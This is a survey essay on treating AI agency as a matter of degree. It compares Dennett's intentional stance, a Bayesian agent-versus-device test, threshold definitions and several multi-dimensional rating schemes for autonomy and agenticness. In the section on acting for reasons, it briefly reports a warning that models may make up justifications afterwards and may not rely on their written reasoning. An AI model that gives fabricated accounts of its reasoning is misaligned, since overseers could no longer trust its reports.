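# Degrees of agency ("agenticness") as a way to assess AI systems

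## Why agency is treated as a matter of degree

Agency is the property of acting towards goals. Some philosophers and AI researchers think it is more useful to ask how much agency a system has, and of what kind, than whether it is an agent. A thermostat, a chess program and a program that books and pays for flights all act towards goals, but they call for very different amounts of care. Two 2023 papers turned this idea into a way of assessing AI systems. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, by Chan and colleagues, examines the harms that may come with more agency. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI, uses the word "agenticness" for how far a system can adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision.

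To rate a system's degree of agency, we need to know what agency is, and philosophers disagree about that. *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (Longin 2020) summarises the standard account of action, which goes back to Donald Davidson. On this account, behaviour counts as an action only if someone does it intentionally, for reasons, and the right beliefs and desires cause it in the right way. An AI system can therefore act only if it has beliefs and desires of its own. Longin thinks no existing system does, because its developers supply the meaning of its internal states. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) points out that AI researchers generally require less. The definition it adopts covers systems that would change how they choose actions if they were aware that their choices influenced the world differently.

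### The intentional stance

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a thing has beliefs and desires if one can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it does, a position he had defended since *Intentional Systems* (1971). To make such a prediction, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and its purpose, and then works out what it ought to want. One then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those wants. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. He contrasts it with the physical stance, in which one predicts behaviour from physical make-up and the laws of physics, and the design stance, in which one assumes that a thing will do what its makers built it to do. Most people use the design stance on an alarm clock, expecting it to ring at the time set.

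The intentional stance works on a surprising range of things. Dennett writes that a chess computer avoids taking an opponent's knight because it knows that it would then lose a rook and does not want to, and that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough. He also applies the stance to clams, apple trees and even lightning. He thinks that any attempt to separate the things that really have beliefs from those that are merely convenient to describe this way would either go on for ever or end in an arbitrary ruling.

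Dennett considers the objection that everything would pass the test. His example is the lectern in his lecture room, which one could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. He excludes the lectern because everyone already knew it would stay put, so attributing beliefs to it adds no predictive power.

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a harder objection. Martians who could predict people particle by particle, as engineers can predict a thermostat, would not need the intentional stance. This seems to imply that people have beliefs only in the eyes of observers who cannot do the physics. Dennett disagrees. He argues that someone can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different movements of fingers and vocal cords, all with the same effect on the market, and that Martians who saw only the particles would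 miss this real pattern. In his view, anyone is free to take up the stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact.

Dennett also uses the thermostat to explain why he sees no sharp line between simple devices and people. He grants it about half a dozen beliefs, and even that is generous, because nothing in the mechanism is specifically about heat. With different attachments, it could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Engineers could give it an eye that can pick out shivering people, an ear, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition would leave fewer other jobs the device could do and tie its internal states more closely to heat and to its particular room. Eventually it would be natural to say that it has beliefs about heat. Each step adds more of the same kind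 of thing, so any dividing line would look arbitrary.

Dennett writes about belief in this essay, but his argument extends easily to agency, and others have applied it there. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a forum post on AI safety, concludes that people should stop arguing about whether future systems will "be agents" and instead debate to what degree they will be.

### From a stance to a probability

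Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. Their observer has two families of models. A "device" model maps inputs directly to outputs. An "agent" model has a goal and usually picks an action that serves it best. Each family, averaged over all its members, gives some probability to the behaviour that the observer has seen. Call these probabilities *D* for devices and *G* for agents. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

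P(agent | behaviour) = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

Suppose the behaviour is nine times as probable under the agent models as under the device models. If the observer starts with even odds, the result is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. An observer who initially thought devices nine times as likely as agents would get 0.5, because multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by nine gives even odds.

This approach explains some of Dennett's examples. *Intentional Systems Theory* (Dennett, 2007) calls the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues explain that its mechanical description, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating", is about as simple as its goal-based one, "keep the temperature close to the setting". A falling stone is easier to describe by Newton's laws, since a desire to reach the ground would not explain why it follows a parabola. The policy network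 of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is easier to describe by a goal. It only reacts to the position on the board, but a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

The experimenters steered a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent models predicted moves towards one of the balloons. The device models predicted each move from the previous move and the kind of cell in front, which allows for about 10^14 different deterministic devices. The table gives each family's misfit, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the triangle's path. Lower values indicate a better fit.

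| Path of the triangle | Misfit as device | Misfit as agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (probability 0.92) |

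These verdicts are sensible, but the probability of being an agent measures the observer's confidence, not the amount of agency. With even starting odds, the odds of being an agent are roughly 900 to 1 for the triangle that went straight to its balloon, and almost 100,000 to 1 for the one that took nearly twice as many steps as it needed. The observer is surer that the second triangle is an agent, but that doesn't make it a hundred times more of one. Likewise, a result of 0.9 expresses confidence that goal-seeking is the better explanation, just as a 90% chance of rain expresses confidence that it will rain, not how heavily.

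The result also depends on which models the observer considers. The path that changes balloons counts as an agent's only because the agent models allow for a change of goal. Without that allowance, their misfit rises from 30.3 to 92.1 and the device description fits better. Neither family describes the random path well, and its score of 0.92 means only that devices do slightly less badly. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective for this sort of reason, whereas Dennett considers the success of the stance objective.

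### A definition with a threshold

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) treats behaviour alone as weak evidence of agency and holds that one has to look at how a system is organised. It gives three necessary and jointly sufficient conditions for agency. This is a threshold view, because a system that fails any of the conditions does not count as an agent at all.

The individuality condition requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. A desk, a pen and a lamp form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If agents needed an observer to draw their boundaries, that observer would need another observer to draw its own, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress because it keeps producing its own parts and membrane.

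Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be a source of activity. This turns out to be hard to pin down. Barandiaran and colleagues first consider energy, but a gliding bird acts while the wind does most of the work. Statistical measures of influence do not settle the matter either, since someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it look almost the same on the way down. Their answer is that an agent sometimes changes the terms on which it interacts with its environment:

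d*S*/d*t* = *F*_Q(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*_Q(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*_T(*S*), where *p* belongs to *Q*

*S* is the state of the system, *E* is the state of the environment, and *Q* is the set of conditions that govern how each affects the other. The equations for *S* and *E* mirror each other. The equation for *p* describes how the system itself alters part of *Q* over some period *T*, and the environment has no corresponding equation. For example, when the diver pushes off from the edge, the conditions change from contact with solid ground to free fall, and physics determines what happens next. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that this account is incomplete, because the modeller often decides what counts as a condition and what counts as an ordinary variable.

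Normativity, the remaining condition, requires the system to act according to norms or goals of its own, so that it can succeed or fail by them. For example, an organism can fail to find food, and this affects whether it survives, whereas a planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity.

Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
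|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming by chemical cues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A gas takes its shape from its container. Osmosis may benefit a cell, but the cell's organisation does not drive it. A tremor comes from the person's own body, but it is not regulated by any norm the person has. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the kitten gets what it needs, but the mother is the one acting. By contrast, a bacterium produces and maintains itself, powers its own movement, and steers in a way that supports the processes that keep it going. An agent is "an autonomous organization capable of adaptively regulating its coupling with the environment" according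 to norms that come from its own conditions for staying viable.

On this account, normativity can still be stronger or weaker, since a system can do better or worse by its own norms. Agency can also extend further over space and time. A bacterium registers only whether a chemical is becoming more or less concentrated. Honeybees, on one proposal that the paper cites, find their way home by restoring an ordered series of visual snapshots. Some birds and mammals use actual distances, and people can think about space and time in symbols. All of them are agents on this view, but of different kinds.

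### Applying the conditions to AI

The 2009 conditions are hard for most AI systems to meet. A developer chooses what a system's training rewards and usually decides where the system begins and ends. Barandiaran and colleagues state that a system which only satisfies norms imposed from outside should not serve as a model of agency, and they give optimisation of an externally fixed function as their example. They do not say that agents have to be alive. Self-sustaining habits or patterns of neural activity might play the role that metabolism plays in a cell, so an artificial agent remains possible in principle.

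One of the three later applied the conditions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) conclude that these models fail on individuality, because people build and maintain them and it is unclear whether the "system" would be the text, the network or the hardware. They conclude that the models also fail on normativity, because their goals come from a training objective that someone else set, and nothing is at stake for them if they do badly. The models fail only partly on asymmetry. A plain model responds to a prompt and then stops, but developers can add memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and interaction with other models. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that such additions make the model more of a source of its own activity. Asymmetry, the condition that engineers have been working on, is therefore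 a matter of degree even for these models.

Some of their supporting evidence is weaker than the main argument. They write that a language model does not detect its mistakes unless someone prompts it to check, but they also report that developers now often build self-evaluation into "reasoning" models. Their remark that models score far below people on tests of agentic work is out of date. Neither weakness affects their conclusion, which rests on where a model's norms come from. They also grant that language models can comfortably count as agents if the mind is a matter of processing information.

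### What a threshold leaves out

Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, argue that thresholds for agency make it harder to understand how chatbots affect social life. Artefacts are taking on roles in companionship, elderly care and education, and they call for attention to "degrees and kinds of social agency" when people decide how to deploy such artefacts. The label "not an agent" would not distinguish a companion chatbot from a spellchecker.

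Longin makes a similar complaint but argues that AI systems do meet the 2009 conditions, because hardware or software separates them from their environment, they use computing resources to act on it, and they pursue goals such as minimising error or maximising reward. This misreads the 2009 paper, which rules out error functions supplied by a programmer. The objection still holds, however, because every AI system passes on Longin's reading and practically every current one fails on the stricter reading. Either way, the threshold does not make the distinction an assessor needs between a humanoid robot and diagnostic software.

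Longin's remedy is a scale with the 2009 conditions at the bottom and Davidson's account at the top. A "minimal theory of mind" might come in between. This is roughly the ability to keep track of what others are aiming at and where they last registered an object, and some psychologists use it to explain how young children and apes pass certain tests of belief. Such a scale is a series of thresholds, and it assumes that whatever meets a higher one also meets those below. That looks doubtful for AI, because a language model might learn to track other people's beliefs quite well while having no norms of its own. It would then arguably meet the middle threshold without meeting the bottom one. It seems better to record such abilities separately than to rank them on one scale.

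Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) still defend a threshold for agency in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*. They agree with Symons and Abumusab that the traditional thresholds fit AI badly because they take human beings as the model, but they insist on a categorical difference between having agency and having some agent-like qualities. People rely on machines but trust agents, so if language models were agents like us, people could give them responsibilities and leave them to carry these out. If they are not, fail-safes have to stay in place. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's own threshold requires that a system's actions and goals always depend on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, its repertoire of possible actions and its environment, and that its actions and goals change these in turn. It does not require life or consciousness. They judge that the language models of the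 time fell short.

The distinction between trust and reliance is good and may matter a lot for questions of responsibility, but it helps less in choosing safeguards. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil themselves want fail-safes for systems that are merely agent-like, and how strong those fail-safes should be surely depends on what the systems can do and how closely people monitor them.

### Three meanings of "degree"

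Saying that one system has more agency than another can therefore mean different things. It can mean that describing the system in terms of goals predicts its behavior better, a sense that comes from Dennett. Orseau and colleagues' probability fits this sense, since it measures how confident an observer should be that such a description beats a mechanical one. It can also mean that the system goes further beyond a threshold, below which systems have no agency at all. On the 2009 account, for example, a bird's agency reaches further than a bacterium's. Or it can mean that the system ranks higher on several dimensions, such as how far ahead it plans, with no fixed point at which agency begins.

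These senses can rank the same two systems in opposite ways. Describing a chess program as having goals works very well for predicting its moves, because it narrows a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen. But the program falls below the 2009 threshold because its designers supplied its goal, while a bacterium passes. When separate dimensions are assessed, the program is strongly goal-directed, but its moves change nothing beyond the board.

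The two 2023 papers treat degrees of agency as varying along several dimensions. Chan and colleagues look at features such as underspecification (how far a system can reach a goal without being told how) and the directness of its impact on the world, while OpenAI's definition of agenticness covers the complexity of goals and environments, adaptability and the need for supervision. The body of Chan and colleagues' paper cites Dennett but does not discuss Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. A language model that sends emails and spends money on its own can therefore rate high by the 2023 standards and still fail their 2009 conditions.

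## Choosing the dimensions on which to rate an AI system

The two 2023 papers each list four dimensions of agency, and the lists overlap less than their similar wording suggests.

### Four characteristics that increase agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to define agency as a yes-or-no property. So many disciplines understand the word in so many ways that people easily talk past one another. They list four characteristics instead, and hold that a system has more agency the more of these it has, particularly in combination:

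- Underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal that people give it without their spelling out how.
- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a human stepping in between.
- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if someone had built or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to make predictions a long way ahead.

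The list draws on principal-agent theory, which economists use to study delegation. Suppose a homeowner (the principal) hires a builder (the agent). The builder acts on the homeowner's behalf, which corresponds to directness of impact. The job may take months, which calls for long-term planning, and the homeowner does not explain how to lay bricks, which is underspecification. The theory also assumes that the two parties have different incentives and information, so the builder may know of a shortcut that the homeowner would never accept. Chan and colleagues treat people as the principal and the AI system as the agent. They trace goal-directedness to a standard AI textbook, in which a rational agent picks whatever action it expects to maximise its performance measure.

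Chan and colleagues use the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. The designers of AlphaGo, for example, gave it the goal of winning at Go and left the moves to the program. Its 37th move in one game against the champion Lee Sedol looked confusing, but the program won the game. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of AI agents, adopted Chan and colleagues' four characteristics as its loose description of an agentic system.

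### OpenAI's four components

Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, also see no clear line between agents and other AI systems. They break agenticness down into four components and give an example of each:

| Component | What it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal complexity | How hard would the goal be for a human, and how wide a range of goals can the system achieve? | A system that correctly answers analytical questions about programming and law rates above one that only sorts the same questions into "programming" and "law". |
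| Environmental complexity | How complex are the settings in which it can succeed? More fields, parties and tools, or a longer period, make a setting more complex. | A system that plays any board game expertly rates above one that plays only chess. |
| Adaptability | How well does it cope with new or unexpected circumstances? | Human customer-service staff rate above an automated service that follows rules. |
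| Independent execution | How reliably does it achieve its goals with little human intervention or supervision? | A car that can drive itself in certain conditions rates above one that needs a driver throughout. |

Both papers exclude consciousness, so an assessor can use either list without first deciding whether a machine could have experiences. Chan and colleagues also leave out emotions and moral agency, and they insist that responsibility for harm stays with people, much as an employer can be liable for hiring negligently. Shavit and colleagues leave out self-motivation and moral patienthood (mattering morally for one's own sake). They expect people to set the system's goals. In their view, a system can rate highly without a body or a human manner, and many digital systems are more agentic than most robots.

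### One task, three systems

Chan and colleagues illustrate their idea with a literature review. Someone with a search engine has to type the queries, click on results, read the papers, follow up their bibliographies, take notes and edit the text. A more agentic system would need only the topic. In 2023, they thought WebGPT, an OpenAI language model that could search and browse the web, could do this "to some extent".

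Research agents have since gone much further. *SearchArt* (2026) describes how products such as OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research form a search strategy, revise their assumptions, look for gaps in what they have found and write a structured report. Some systems divide the work between a planner and several sub-agents, according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026). Rough ratings on the two lists might look like this:

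| Dimension | Search engine | WebGPT | Research agent of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Low | Medium | High |
| Directness of impact | Low | Low | Low |
| Goal-directedness | Medium | High | High |
| Long-term planning | Low | Medium | High |
| Goal complexity | Low | Medium | High |
| Environmental complexity | Low | Medium | High |
| Adaptability | Low | Medium | High |
| Independent execution | Low | Medium | High |

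A search engine already rates medium on goal-directedness because it ranks pages by some measure of relevance. A modern research agent rates high because developers can train it against very explicit targets. *QUEST* (2026), for example, pairs each training question with a tree of criteria that a grader can verify. *QUEST* also has its agent keep compact summaries of its findings so that it can continue a long search without losing track.

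Directness of impact is the exception and hardly rises. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) gives a research agent only three tools: search the web, fetch a page and stop. None of them changes anything, and a person still has to read the report and decide what to do with it. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, include only systems with write access to a computer, so a research agent that can only read would not qualify. If its owner also lets it email the findings to clients, its rating for directness goes up.

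OpenAI's "goal complexity" combines how difficult a system's goals are with how wide a range of goals it has, which makes it awkward to apply to a search engine. No human could rank billions of web pages in a second, so its goal is arguably very difficult. It rates low only because its range of goals is so narrow. An assessor would do better to note difficulty and range separately.

### A recommender and a chess program

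The two lists agree fairly well about literature reviews, but not about every system. A recommender that a video platform has trained to maximise how much people watch over the coming months rates high on most of Chan and colleagues' list. Its developers set a measurable goal and leave it to find the videos that serve it. It may pass over the video most likely to get a click today if another is more likely to bring the viewer back tomorrow. No editor approves its choices, although viewers still decide what to watch. Chan and colleagues report that YouTube, Meta and Spotify had already deployed recommenders based on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward.

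On OpenAI's list, the same recommender does well on independent execution and reasonably well on adaptability, but it has a single goal on a single platform and couldn't, for example, book a flight. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, rates a similar recommender on eight dimensions and also finds an uneven profile. The recommender rates high on goal-directedness, low to moderate on autonomy because it only responds to users, and very low on the ability to reflect on its own goals.

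A chess program rates high on three of Chan and colleagues' characteristics, since it works out for itself how to reach a clear objective and looks many moves ahead. It rates low only on directness of impact. Its weakness on OpenAI's list is that it has only one goal and an environment of 64 squares with fixed rules. Shavit and colleagues nevertheless count Deep Blue, the IBM program that defeated Garry Kasparov, among earlier generations of agentic systems. This is a little odd, given that they specify complex environments in their definition.

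Two changes to the chess program show how the two lists differ. If its owner lets it bet real money on its games, its rating for directness of impact on Chan and colleagues' list rises sharply, while its ratings on OpenAI's list barely change. If it instead learns every other board game, both goal complexity and environmental complexity rise on OpenAI's list, but its ratings on Chan and colleagues' list stay about the same.

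The lists differ because they serve different purposes. Chan and colleagues are looking for sources of harm, and a system with one narrow goal can do a lot of harm if it pursues that goal for years among millions of people. Shavit and colleagues also care about harm, and most of their paper proposes safeguards, but their definition rates how much a system can accomplish on someone's behalf. In their opening example, a user asks for help baking a chocolate cake that evening, and the assistant works out the ingredients, finds sellers and has everything delivered with a printed recipe. Chan and colleagues' list is therefore better for assessing a recommender system, while Shavit and colleagues' list is more useful for choosing an office assistant.

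### Agency and capability

Agenticness as Shavit and colleagues define it is hard to separate from how well a system performs a given task and how general its capabilities are, although they write that it is conceptually distinct from both. Their definition concerns what a system can achieve, and goal complexity includes the range of goals the system can achieve, which is the same thing as generality. Their examples also refer to performance, since one system answers questions "correctly" and another plays board games "expertly".

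They reply that better performance and greater generality may "unlock" a system's ability to act as an agent in certain contexts. They cite *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper, which argues that more capable AI makes new ways of working with it possible, but that designers and users choose among them. For example, a model that could run a project alone can still be used as a tool that answers one question at a time.

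Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) give an example of this in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. A user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and the model and its tools are the same in every version of the example. In one version, the user plans the work, and the agent suggests search queries and summarises reports on request. In another, the agent plans the work, does the reading and asks the user which literature to explore further.

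The reply works for independent execution, which developers can raise or lower without changing the model, but not for goal complexity, because a system that can achieve a wider range of goals has higher goal complexity by definition. It is more accurate to say that performance is necessary for agenticness but not sufficient. A program that detects tumours better than any radiologist may have very little agenticness, but a system that fails at most of what it attempts can't have much.

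The choice of dimensions matters most for systems that act independently but perform badly. Shavit and colleagues imagine an assistant whose user asks it to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and which instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. Under OpenAI's definition, this mistake makes the assistant less agentic because it did not achieve the user's goal. On Chan and colleagues' list, the mistake might lower the rating for underspecification, which also concerns what a system can accomplish, but directness of impact stays high because the assistant spent the money without human involvement. An assessor who used only OpenAI's definition could therefore rate an error-prone system as less agentic and worry less about it.

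Newer work has not escaped the problem. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, collect tests for five dimensions of agenticness and complain that an existing set of benchmarks measures only specific capabilities. Yet one of the measures they list under "environmental interaction" is a score for finding one's way:

SPL = (1/*N*) Σ *S*ᵢ × *ℓ*ᵢ / max(*p*ᵢ, *ℓ*ᵢ)

*N* is the number of trials. For each trial, *S*ᵢ is 1 if the system reaches its destination and 0 if it does not, *ℓ*ᵢ is the length of the shortest path, and *p*ᵢ is the length of the path the system took. The resulting score measures skill. In Orseau and colleagues' experiment, the triangle that took 66 steps when 36 were enough would score 36/66, or about 0.55, and the triangle that went straight to its balloon would score 1. But the observer was more confident that the slower triangle was an agent.

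It seems best to record capability separately. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for large companies, has one scale for what an agent can technically do and another for how much autonomy the company allows it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) has a separate scale for generality.

### Autonomy and the factory robot

Chan and colleagues also separate agency from autonomy, which they define, following the roboticist George Bekey, as the ability to operate without a human operator for a long period. They think autonomy corresponds mainly to directness of impact but includes parts of the other three characteristics. They describe many factory robots as highly autonomous but conclude that these robots "do not have agency" because they work strictly inside a factory and affect only the product they are making.

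Chan and colleagues' four characteristics only partly support this claim. A robot arm that welds car doors by repeating programmed movements rates low on underspecification, because engineers have specified every movement, and low on long-term planning. Its goal-directedness is modest at best. But it welds each door without a human intermediary, so it rates high on directness of impact. Together, these ratings amount to a little agency, whereas "do not have agency" is the kind of yes-or-no verdict that Chan and colleagues wanted to avoid.

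The reasons Chan and colleagues give fit the list even less well, because none of the four characteristics concerns how far a system's effects spread or whether its designers intended them. Suppose the engineers replace the robot's program with one that works out how to weld unfamiliar parts and plans a week's production. The robot would still be inside the factory and affect only the product, but it would rate higher on underspecification and planning. Chan and colleagues' own examples of increasingly agentic systems include reinforcement learning for cooling data centres, which also serves one intended outcome inside a building. They are probably right that an ordinary factory robot has little agency, but its detailed programming explains this better than its confinement to a factory. If the reach of a system's effects matters, it should be rated as a separate dimension.

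For Feng and colleagues, by contrast, agency depends largely on what a system has the means to do, and autonomy on how much its designers involve the user. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy, while one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has higher agency and lower autonomy.

### Acting for reasons

The philosopher Leonard Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, an article in the *Philosophical Quarterly*, treats autonomy as part of agency. The article proposes five dimensions:

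- Goal-directedness starts from Dennett's test of whether attributing goals helps to predict behaviour. It is higher in a system that weighs up the outcomes of its actions than in one that repeats whatever has paid off before. Psychologists test animals for this by making a food unappealing and watching whether the animal stops working for it.
- Autonomy is the ability to start acting unprompted and, at a higher level, to rely on learning more than on built-in knowledge.
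- Efficacy is direct impact on the world, without help from anyone else.
- Planning follows Chan and colleagues' definition, but the system must also have learned that some outcomes are worth reaching for what they make possible later.
- Intentionality is the ability to act for reasons.

In Dung's account, one system has more agency than another if it rates at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Many pairs of systems therefore can't be ranked. For example, a bacterium rates higher than a chess program on autonomy and efficacy but lower on planning. Dung also requires a system to have goals to count as an agent at all. Every living thing meets this requirement, and so does a chess engine. A robot that picks its movements at random does not, even though it might act without help.

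Some details of Dung's account fit the AI systems of 2026 poorly. Dung reserves high efficacy for systems that act on the physical world, but software that moves money can have large effects without doing so. Dung's example of a system without minimal autonomy is ChatGPT, which waits for a prompt, but Staufer and colleagues describe browser agents that run in the background and respond to event triggers.

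The new dimension is intentionality, which neither 2023 list includes. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, and endorse or revise them as a result. Suppose a research agent leaves a retracted paper out of a literature review because its training penalised citing such papers. An agent that acts for reasons would also treat the retraction as a reason to leave the paper out, and could reconsider if, for example, the review were about scientific fraud.

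This is hard to rate because both agents might produce the same review and give the same explanation for it. Dung suggests examining a system's verbal reasoning, testing its ability to monitor its own thinking, and tracking its internal representations. But Shavit and colleagues warn that a system that has to justify its behaviour afterwards is likely to make up its reasoning, and that models sometimes do not rely on the reasoning they write out before answering.

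Philosophers also disagree about what acting for reasons requires. Patrick Butlin argues that some reinforcement learning systems already do it, because they choose actions by using facts that count in favour of those actions. Dung counts that ability as goal-directedness and thinks acting for reasons requires more. Dung also assumes that acting for reasons does not require consciousness, but admits that this is controversial.

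*Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) avoids these difficulties by rating what a system observably does and setting mental states aside. That seems sensible for most assessments, since a system can spend someone's money without having reasons in Dung's sense. But Dung is also interested in whether an AI system's own interests could matter morally, and that question may be hard to answer without the fifth dimension.

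The table below matches up the three lists. The matches are approximate.

| What the dimension covers | Chan and colleagues | Shavit and colleagues | Dung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuing a goal | Goal-directedness | Assumed | Goal-directedness |
| Finding the means | Underspecification | Adaptability | Autonomy (learning) |
| Acting without human help | Directness of impact | Independent execution | Efficacy; autonomy (starting unprompted) |
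| Looking ahead | Long-term planning | Part of environmental complexity | Planning |
| Difficulty and range | None | Goal complexity; environmental complexity | None |
| Acting for reasons | None | None | Intentionality |
| Main purpose | Finding sources of harm | Judging what people can delegate | Comparing humans, animals and AI systems |

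## Setting levels and measuring them

The two 2023 papers describe what to assess but don't define low or high ratings. Chan and colleagues say that a system has more agency the more it has of their four characteristics, and Shavit and colleagues compare pairs of systems. Without a scale, two assessors who agree on every fact about a system can still rate it differently.

### Levels on four dimensions

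In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel proposed rating AI systems from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions, which are autonomy, efficacy (how far a system can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality.

The autonomy scale is adapted from the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels for self-driving cars. The "principal" is the person or group the system acts for.

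| Level | AI agent | Car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | The driver does everything |
| 1 | Does one automated task, while the principal directly oversees the rest | One automated function assists the driver |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks, while the principal stays ready to take control | Several functions work together, and the driver stays engaged |
| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions | Drives itself in certain conditions, with a driver ready to take over |
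| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances | Needs no driver in certain conditions |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight or control | Needs no driver anywhere |

The goal complexity scale starts with systems that have no goal, followed by systems that pursue a single goal, systems that break a goal into subgoals, and finally systems that generate their own goals. Generality runs from one speciality, such as a single game, to every cognitive task humans can do.

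Efficacy combines judgements about how much the system can change its environment and what kind of environment it is. In a "mediated" environment, the system affects the world only through people, for example by giving them advice.

| Impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

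A robot with a few limited movements, an influential adviser and a program with complete control of a simulated world would all receive a 3. An assessor who sees only that number can't tell whether the system could injure someone. An agent that pays a bill online also fits none of the three environments, because it handles no physical objects, needs no person to make the payment, and spends real money.

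Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply their scales to four systems and call each set of levels an "agentic profile":

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Claude with tools rates at least as high as ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo on every dimension, so it has more agency than either under Dung's rule for comparing systems. The rule does not rank Claude against the Waymo car, because the car has more autonomy and efficacy but handles a narrower range of tasks.

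Some of these ratings are debatable. AlphaGo gets a 3 for autonomy because people have to start and end its games and deal with technical problems. But it chooses every move itself, which sounds more like level 4, "all tasks in certain circumstances". ChatGPT-3.5 gets a 3 for goal complexity, the level for systems that can break a complex goal into subgoals. Yet Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that it lacks the reasoning to do this for sufficiently complex goals. Verbal definitions leave room for disagreements like these, and a test for each level would reduce them.

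### Rating autonomy by what the user does

Feng and colleagues define the levels of autonomy by the user's role. The descriptions below follow their example of research on generative AI.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the agent's plan, does some of the research and can take over the agent's part |
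| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and does the work |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords and signs off on important actions |
| 5 | Observer | Watches a log of the agent's activity and can only switch the agent off |

The same system can be at very different levels on this scale and on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's. Feng and colleagues' calculator agent, which runs all day without supervision, would be at level 5 on this scale because its user only observes. It would be at about level 1 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, where levels rise with the share of the work that a system can do, because it does a single automated task.

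*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) keeps these five levels and adds five for "agency", meaning what a system can perceive and affect. This definition is narrower than agency as acting towards goals, and it does not cover planning.

1. The system works only with the text that people give it.
2. It can use safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields.
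3. It can read outside sources but can't change them.
4. It can make changes that are cheap to undo, such as saving a draft.
5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as paying money or filing a final document.

Safin and Balta plot autonomy and agency on separate axes. A system that scans new legislation all day and posts briefings to an internal dashboard has high autonomy but can only read its outside sources. A system that updates official records whenever an official tells it to has high agency and low autonomy. Requiring an official's approval lowers a payment system's autonomy, but the payment remains just as hard to reverse.

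They call the axes "orthogonal" but also write that the two are coupled. These statements are compatible because any combination of levels is possible, but some are unwise, since a system that works alone gives people fewer chances to catch its mistakes.

### Measuring autonomy

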